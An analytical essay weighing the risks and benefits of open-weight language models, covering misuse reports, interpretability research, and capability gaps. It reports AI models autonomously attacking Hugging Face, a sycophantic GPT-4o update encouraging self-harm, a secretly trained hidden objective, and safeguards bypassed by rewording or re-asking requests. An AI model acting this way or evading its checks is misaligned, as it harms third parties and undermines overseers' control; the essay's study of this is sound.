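Researchers who doubt that AI will transform terrorism argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this, but replies that an altered model on a private computer fits that description, and that no company can see what the computer's owner asks it. The reply is plausible as a forecast. It also means that a lack of recorded cases should reassure us little, because a plotter who used such a model carefully would leave investigators little to find unless they seized the computer.

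### When closed models refused to help

Others defend models without guardrails by citing security work, which Hartford's essay doesn't mention. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that these models can help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police might use an altered model to simulate attacks. GitHub bans material that directly supports attacks in progress but allows code that people could turn into malware. It told the Financial Times that it allows this code because doing so benefits security researchers overall.

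These benefits are hard to measure, partly because attackers and defenders need much the same abilities. A program that finds a way into a network is useful both to a company testing its defences and to a thief. Some of the ten websites that Lin and colleagues list under hacking are presented as assistants for security professionals. None of these sources includes a count of the attacks that defenders prevented with an uncensored model.

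The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026, which Zuckerberg later cited. The company needed to analyse logs of the attack quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried leading closed models through the developers' paid services. The logs were full of real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the attacker's control servers, and the services' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

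Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says its approach to the analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in the logs left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the disclosure attracted more attention than the attack, which was one of the first known to be carried out by an autonomous AI.

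Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, according to The Stack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

The episode is evidence for the modest claim. The weights helped when the closed alternatives had failed, and the company could keep sensitive data on its own machines. Hugging Face has an interest in telling the story because its business depends on open models, but its explanation is specific and believable.

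The case gives less support to uncensored versions. Hugging Face does not describe GLM-5.2 as uncensored and appears to have used the model as Z.ai released it. A model can comply with enough requests to be useful for security work and still refuse others. The developers of the closed models could also have solved the problem by loosening restrictions for verified security teams, although that would not have kept the data in-house.

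The attack also did not come from an open model, so the case doesn't show defenders repairing harm that open release had caused. That part of Howard's argument is harder to support, and the evidence on it is mixed. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and patch flaws may still be ahead of attackers with open ones. If so, defenders currently benefit from the strongest models not being public. According to the same report, open models are less than a year behind, so defenders have only a short time to fix the flaws that closed models find. Sexual text about children and deceptive news sites involve no flaw to patch, and none of the defensive uses on record would help the people affected.

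## Research that needed the weights

EleutherAI published its models in 2021 mainly so that safety researchers could study their internal workings, which a paid service doesn't allow. Someone with the weights can record the activity inside a model as it processes a sentence, change part of that activity and see how the output changes. If the developer has also published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, a researcher can see when an ability appears. With the training data as well, the researcher can repeat the rest of the training from a checkpoint on altered text.

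Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model and make an experiment impossible to repeat. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises scientists to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and tells reviewers they may reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without addressing the problems this causes. Open releases can still contain mistakes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out one of EleutherAI's Pythia models because its checkpoints might not match the published order of the training data.

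### How GPT-2 picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

The researchers studied the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word's position to another. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with what it had produced for a similar sentence about three random people. If this narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, the head had been helping. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards to the heads those depend on.

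"Interpretability in the Wild" identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use that signal to direct a third group's attention away from John, and the third group copies the remaining name into the answer. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over sentences with other names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's gap between the scores for Mary and John.

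Wang and colleagues also reported where the explanation failed. When they switched off the main name-copying heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. They were able to use the circuit to cause errors in GPT-2. Adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, though they acknowledged that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

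Other researchers could later test this explanation on exactly the same weights. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a small part of GPT-2 that could do the task alone, then for another that shared as few connections with it as possible. Both parts picked the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections they used between them. When the researchers removed either part from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other part was still in place. This suggests that neither is simply a spare copy of the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account of how a model does a task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

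*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-2's mistakes, which earlier tests had mostly obscured by averaging results. The 2022 circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences GPT-2 gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The researchers then added back 63 omitted pieces, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence. On new sentences, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% and barely affected the correct answers. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2's correct answers well but its errors poorly, which is a serious limitation for safety research, where people usually want to explain failures.

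### Following a model through training

OpenAI published only the finished GPT-2. EleutherAI built Pythia so that people could also study how a model changes during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 base models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints per model. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. It used the same data order for all sizes and published a tool that shows the training text used at each step.

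Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's published training data and intermediate checkpoints to rerun the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the test the researchers had chosen. Nobody outside Meta could do the same with Llama, because Meta has not published Llama's training data or intermediate checkpoints.

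Other public models were less suitable for such work. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used Pythia because the training data differed slightly across the GPT-Neo models. Other families came with very few checkpoints or none.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name task and three others through Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much disturbing each connection would change the model's answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-copying heads appeared after two to eight billion tokens in models of very different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. Some heads later stopped performing their function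 and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. If this holds more widely, findings from a small model may also apply to a larger one or to one trained for longer.

Later work confirms that the heads change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied a different circuit in Pythia's one-billion-parameter model and two other models of similar size. This circuit is made up of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Xu could recognise two-thirds of the final circuit's heads within the first 2% of training. But many other early heads later dropped out of the circuit, so the early and final circuits overlapped by only about a third. Switching off some of the dropped heads still had an effect, even though they no longer looked like induction heads. Sorting heads by which words they attend to can therefore miss part of a circuit,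 and a diagram made early in training can become outdated.

All these results could depend on chance in a single training run. *PolyPythias* (2025) addresses this with 45 extra runs, giving each of five model sizes ten versions with different random seeds. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

### What tuning changes inside a model

Meta and Mistral published both base and tuned versions of many of their models, so outsiders could compare what happens inside each. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison for models from both companies. The activity at any point in a model is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones, which gave a direction in the model's activity that stands for truth. They found a direction for refusal similarly, using harmful and harmless requests.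 They could then push the activity along either direction and see whether the model behaved differently.

The truth direction was nearly the same before and after tuning, and the one from the base model also worked in the tuned version. Facts were also stored in the same places, although tuning changed some of the ways the model represented them. The refusal directions were different, and the base model's had only a limited effect on the tuned version. Tuning seems to build much of the refusal mechanism itself but mostly reuse the base model's knowledge of the world. This is weak evidence against txrx0000's view of tuning as a general distortion, and it helps explain why people can remove refusals so easily without ruining the model.

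*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, is consistent with this result. It reports that models learn most of their core knowledge before tuning, and that later attempts to erase it don't last. Developers of erasure methods often report that a model withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests even the best methods resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

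Only some of this research needed a base model. Wang and colleagues needed the weights of a small model that could do the name task, and a tuned one might have worked as well. The Pythia studies are about how a base model forms, so they needed one and its checkpoints. Comparing base models with their tuned versions required the weights of both, which rules out gpt-oss and Llama 3.3. Much safety research needs only a tuned model. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1, a tuned model, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

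### Millidge's case for open models

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2023 that almost every open release until then had probably helped alignment. He expected alignment to be solved through many practical experiments rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and most such experiments require the weights. He estimated that even the largest laboratories each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, and that they tended to pursue similar ideas. Academics and hobbyists were far more numerous and had more varied ideas.

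He asked readers to imagine that nobody had released a large language model after Google's BERT, which came out shortly before GPT-2. People would still have studied BERT and image models, but most of the research on the internals of newer language models would not exist, nor would the many tuning experiments that soon followed Llama.

The work on GPT-2 and Pythia supports him, but his thought experiment exaggerates what any single release added, because it removes all of them at once. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, researchers could have used the Brown students' copy or trained a small model themselves, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. But the official release gave everyone the same model to study. Wang and colleagues aptly compared their detailed study of one model to biologists' work on model organisms. Their 2022 result was easy to check in 2026 partly because so many people were already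 working on that model.

Closed laboratories have since done much of this kind of work on their own models. In March 2025, Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, when writing a poem, the model chose possible rhymes before writing the line that led up to them. That month it also described an exercise in which four teams tried to discover an objective that its researchers had secretly trained into a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is good evidence for Millidge's premise that deep access matters, although the training data may have helped as much as the weights. The exercise also shows that a company can arrange such access without publishing anything.

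Some important findings concern models that outsiders could not have studied, and work on GPT-2 would not have revealed them. OpenAI identified two of its own models as the attackers of Hugging Face in July 2026, and Meta found high-risk biological abilities in Muse Spark early in its training.

Millidge also went too far in claiming that almost nothing can be done to align a model through its inputs and outputs. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The testers didn't need the weights to find these problems, and OpenAI could not have recalled an open model in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that several studies of how fine-tuning removes safeguards used paid services that let customers fine-tune a closed model.

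### Whether it speeds up capabilities as well

Critics point out that open weights also help people make models more powerful. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes Pythia as widely used in research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters and data. Developers use these formulas to plan larger models. The team behind Zephyr used Mistral 7B's weights to make a more helpful assistant and did not consider safety.

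Millidge answers that capabilities research depends much less on open weights. Companies have a commercial reason to do it on their own models, much of it consists of collecting data or trying out designs, and people who build products can usually rent a model. There is less incentive to do alignment research, and it more often requires access to a model's internals, so he thought that restricting open models would slow it down more than capabilities research. His argument is convincing for research on circuits, which has so far been of little use for building stronger models, but less so for tuning, where the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. None of the studies here compares how much open weights have helped each kind of research.

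Millidge also said his view would hold only while open models were far behind the frontier. In 2023, he thought they had not advanced much beyond GPT-3, which was then three years old. He would change his mind if open models started to advance the frontier, or if someone released code for agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. Casper and colleagues put the gap at six to 12 months, so his argument supports a new release today less than it supported Llama 2.

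### How many papers use open weights

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software then removed false matches ("Solar" usually refers to the sun, not the model), papers that only mentioned a model, and statements that a chatbot had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, from papers that used several, because a comparison of many models will usually include an open one anyway.

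| Papers from January to June 2026 | One model family | Several families |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 16,125 | 29,000 |
| Used any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| Used Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Used Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |

About 72% of these papers used an open-weight model family. Llama appeared in about 13,300 papers in six months and Mistral in about 3,600, but their shares are falling. In 2024, Llama appeared in 58.7% of the papers that used several families.

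These numbers are better read as an upper limit on how much research needed the weights. A paper counts even if its researchers only typed questions into an open model, which they could have done with a closed one. Dunivin also labels whole model families as open or closed, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen models would count as using an open model. The classifier that decided whether researchers had actually used a model was right about 89% of the time.

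Dunivin concludes that price, performance, language and local ties probably matter more to scientists than a commitment to open science. Among papers that used one model family, those from Chinese institutions used Chinese open models far more often than papers with no apparent link to China (37.1% compared with 9.2%, after adjusting for field and date), and used other open models slightly less often.

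An earlier count bears more directly on whether research needed the weights, because it separates customising a model from simply using it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, collected 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 large reusable models of all kinds. From the sentences around each citation, the team used a language model to classify whether the researchers had used the cited model, customised it or only mentioned it, then corrected the totals for classification errors. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40% of adoptions, compared with 18% for closed models.

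That difference suggests that many scientists do take advantage of being able to change a model. But models that process images made up 62% of all use, so the pattern may not hold for language models. Use of closed models also grew much faster between 2020 and 2023, by 423% a year compared with 24% for open ones. Neither count separates base models from tuned ones.

### What researchers still lack

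Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer. One is how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training. Removing whole technical subjects from the training data, such as parts of biology, can work fairly well, but filtering out toxic text does much less to prevent toxic behaviour. Even a model trained without any information about biological weapons can answer questions about them if someone includes a textbook in the prompt.

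Another open question is how to test a model as an attacker would use it. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe data or similar measures, but only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training a model to resist such changes. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't build on unreported tests. It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough, since thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

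Researchers also have no reliable way to trace a model once people have changed it. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but compression, merging or more fine-tuning may erase it. Methods that infer a model's parent from its weights would need millions of comparisons to cover Hugging Face, and they don't yet handle merged models well. Researchers face legal obstacles too, because several major developers of open models don't consistently promise good-faith safety testers protection from legal action, and some have terms that restrict testing their safeguards.

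## What the record cannot show

A company that sells access to a closed model can see how customers use it, but Meta and Mistral can't see how people use downloaded copies of their models. The public therefore knows much more about the misuse of closed models, which makes it hard to say whether open models have done more or less harm.

### What a company with logs can count

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. It sorts 13,873 actions by technique. For instance, 560 of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The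 sample includes only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so it doesn't show how common hackers are among Anthropic's users.

Nobody could produce such figures for GPT-J or Llama. Meta, like anyone else, can count downloads and read what outside investigators publish. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic also uses tips from partners and public sources, but it can follow them up by examining the account and banning it.

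The logs can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write reports on each victim, including how much money they hoped to take in total. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The network's messages suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

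Another case in the same report involved open models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other status reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own machines.

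OpenAI found out about the open models only because a user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports. If the user had edited them with Qwen, the logs would have contained little more than a refused request. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that made the same mistake with its work reports. Such slips are a poor basis for estimating how much people misuse open models, because careful operators don't make them.

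The gap can be smaller when people rent an open model instead of running it at home. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a specialised hosting company knows which models its customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Without such an arrangement, the developer can't see how people use the rented models either.

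Companies that keep their models closed also miss a lot of misuse. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that the companies had authorised him to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Security researchers identified him because they received a copy of his working files from a hacked server, where he had also edited his CV. That carelessness would probably have exposed him even if he had used an open model.

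### Benefits that nobody logs

Much of the good that people do with open models also goes unrecorded. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal. The model is useful there because the phone doesn't need to send anything to a server, but for the same reason, someone would have to visit the farms to find out how many crops it saved.

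Kapoor and colleagues call the economic benefits of open models largely undocumented. A year later, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still found few studies of them and turned to two related estimates, neither of which measured the effect of an open-weight model. One valued open science at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the European Union. The other predicted that open-source software would add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run.

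It is unclear whether the record misses more of the harm or more of the good. Harm may be underreported because criminals hide what they do, while companies advertise their successes. But victims complain, police and journalists look for wrongdoing, and few people write about routine uses such as sorting invoices. Download counts can't settle the question because they don't show how people used the models.

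### What zero reports rule out

Many incidents of misuse can go unreported if each is unlikely to become public. If people have misused a model *N* times, and each incident has the same independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − *d*)^*N*. For small *d*, this is about e^(−*dN*), which falls to 5% when *dN* is about 3. At 95% confidence, zero reports therefore rule out only values of *N* above about 3/*d*.

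If *d* is 10%, that means more than about 30 incidents; if *d* is 1%, it means more than about 300. Both values are illustrative, because nobody has measured *d* for any of the four releases. The 95% means that with more incidents than this, complete silence would have been less than 5% likely. It is not the probability that fewer incidents happened, which also depends on how likely one thought incidents were beforehand.

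An incident becomes public only if someone detects it, traces it to the right model and publishes the finding, so *d* is the product of the chances of those three steps. If, again only for illustration, people detect half of all incidents, trace a tenth of those and publish half of what they trace, then *d* is 2.5%, and zero reports rule out only totals above about 120 incidents. Tracing is probably the hardest step for text. Investigators can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, and even for WormGPT, the link to GPT-J came mostly from the seller.

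The record for the four releases includes a few reported cases, but they don't show how many incidents occurred, because the share of incidents that get reported is unknown. Five reports would suggest about 50 incidents if 10% are reported and about 500 if 1% are. Counts of uncensored models can't fill this gap because they measure uploads, not use.

Real incidents are also not independent, which can make an absence of reports even less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody is looking for a certain kind of harm. Then the chance of no reports is at least 10%, however many incidents there are, so zero reports can't rule out any number of incidents at 95% confidence. OpenAI's monitoring of forums in 2019 had this weakness when it came to state agencies.

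### Phishing with and without open weights

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show the marginal effect of a release, because nobody can rerun 2023 without Llama. Comparing phishing before and after the Llama leak wouldn't work well either, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for making the best possible comparison. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps, including Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (sending fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient).

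The first step is to say who the attacker is and what they would do. Hazell clearly described a low-skilled criminal who plans the scam and leaves the writing to a language model. The second step is to establish how much harm already happens without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate the total damage they do.

Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them, so a well-written email may never reach its target. Hazell said little about how well these filters work.

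The fourth step is to find evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis in Hazell's study of how an open model would help a scammer get around the filters. The added risk also depends on what the scammer would have used instead. GPT-J could help someone who wrote poor English and had no other AI, but it had less to offer someone who could use ChatGPT, as the Cambodian network did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian spies who used Claude to set up phishing websites, send the emails and check which attacks had worked. Closed models can clearly support large-scale phishing, but Anthropic was able to disrupt the operation once it noticed. Nobody can disrupt an operation this way if it runs on an open model. How much that adds to the risk depends on how quickly companies with closed models catch people misusing them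 and how easily those people open new accounts, and nobody has published good numbers on either.

The fifth step is to consider how defenders could respond, for example with better filters, some of which may themselves use open models. Hazell discussed defences that use AI but didn't examine whether people needed more of them. Finally, the researcher should state the assumptions behind the conclusion. An important one here is that writing the message is the hard part, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that it often isn't. The dating scam seems to have got much of its attention from targeted advertisements. In a separate Russian operation, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. If reaching people is the hard part, making text easier to write helps less than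 it seems to.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete by this standard, and the exception concerned child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues say an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish an increase in risk by itself. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, others need little skill to use it.

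Benefits need the same comparison. Kapoor and colleagues concede that if people choose open models mainly for their quality, the gains that advocates credit to openness may not materialise. Their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for harms that nobody has anticipated.

### The record comes from weaker models

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better tools than attackers. Open models have improved a lot since then. On the research group Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, when it was well ahead of the first Llama. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 152. The average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 was only eight points, so the best open models are now much closer to the best closed ones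 than to GPT-2, GPT-J or Mistral 7B.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of open and closed models on two kinds of test. One consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used after its break-in, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier.

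AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do. But the simulated networks have no staff defending them, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the separate tasks, but AISI got past this just by asking again. Open models were also much cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

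Other estimates vary but are all in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. The last figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since AISI's comparison, because the tests are different. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. It also warned that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, making them look worse than they are. Doubling Epoch AI's overall figure for May 2026 would still give about eight months.

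The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare, but what an attacker can do depends on the model's absolute ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, had turned security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them in an update. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. Quick fixes are one of the main reasons to expect defenders to cope better in computer security than in biology, and this result somewhat weakens that reason. Experience with the early models could not have revealed the problem, because they weren't good enough to turn fixes into attacks.

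### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence about open models comes from organisations with something to gain. Security companies find many of the threats and sell protection against them, so they have a reason to make a threat sound serious, but they also see attacks that nobody else does. Uren's account of the Ethiopian hacker appeared in a newsletter whose sponsor, the security firm Trail of Bits, had just started a joint project with OpenAI. Uren argues that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors and that governments should work on securing computer systems instead, so he isn't merely repeating a sponsor's message.

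OpenAI and Anthropic compete with open models, and publishing misuse reports lets them advertise monitoring that open models lack. They also have a reason to publish less, because each case shows customers that criminals use their product. The reports can include only what the companies caught, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases it found rather than typical ones. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious use of its strongest models except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their output). Safeguards may well explain this, but the calculation about silence also applies to closed models, even if *d* is probably higher for them.

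A developer of open weights can know of few abuses without hiding any. Advocates of openness such as Mozilla and Hugging Face have reasons to collect success stories. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals change tactics faster than hospitals can.

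Academic work isn't entirely separate from these interests. Kapoor's 24 co-authors include people from EleutherAI, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Their framework places the burden of proof on those who claim that open models add risk, whereas Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank, want developers to demonstrate safety before they release an advanced model. With so little evidence, the choice of who bears that burden can decide the outcome. AISI has no model to sell, which makes its comparison more trustworthy than most, but the comparison measures models' capabilities rather than how people use them.

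Statements that go against a source's interest deserve extra weight. Mozilla admits that open models reach production less often than closed ones. OpenAI reports that none of the videos it found attacking Takaichi had more than four views, although a dangerous campaign would have made OpenAI's work look more important.

### Seven years without a catastrophe

The full GPT-2 has been public since November 2019, and in the seven years since, nobody has recorded a catastrophe caused by an open-weight language model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse, but said this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety." That goes too far, because people would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, even if they might not learn which model the attacker had used.

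A period without a known catastrophe is stronger evidence against a high rate of catastrophes than against a low one. Suppose a reader starts by giving a 50% chance to the theory that open models cause catastrophes at a steady average rate, and a 50% chance to the theory that they never cause any. The reader also assumes that any catastrophe would become known. The table shows, for illustrative rates, the probability the reader should still give the first theory after a period without a catastrophe.

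| Expected rate of catastrophes | Chance of seven quiet years | Belief after seven quiet years | Belief after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 years | 3% | 3% | 27% |
| One every 5 years | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| One every 10 years | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| One every 50 years | 87% | 47% | 49% |

Seven years without a disaster practically refute the idea that open models cause disasters frequently. A reader who saw a 50% chance that the rate is one per decade should lower that to 33%. But seven years are almost no evidence against a rate of one every 50 years, which could still be unacceptable if the disaster were an engineered epidemic.

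The last column applies if open models have been strong enough to cause a catastrophe for only about the past two years. In that case, belief in one disaster per decade falls only to 45%. Even two years may be too long, since GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and the Firefox result is from October.

The record is strong evidence that GPT-2, GPT-J, the early Llamas and Mistral 7B will not cause a catastrophe by themselves, but only weak evidence about the strongest open models of 2026.
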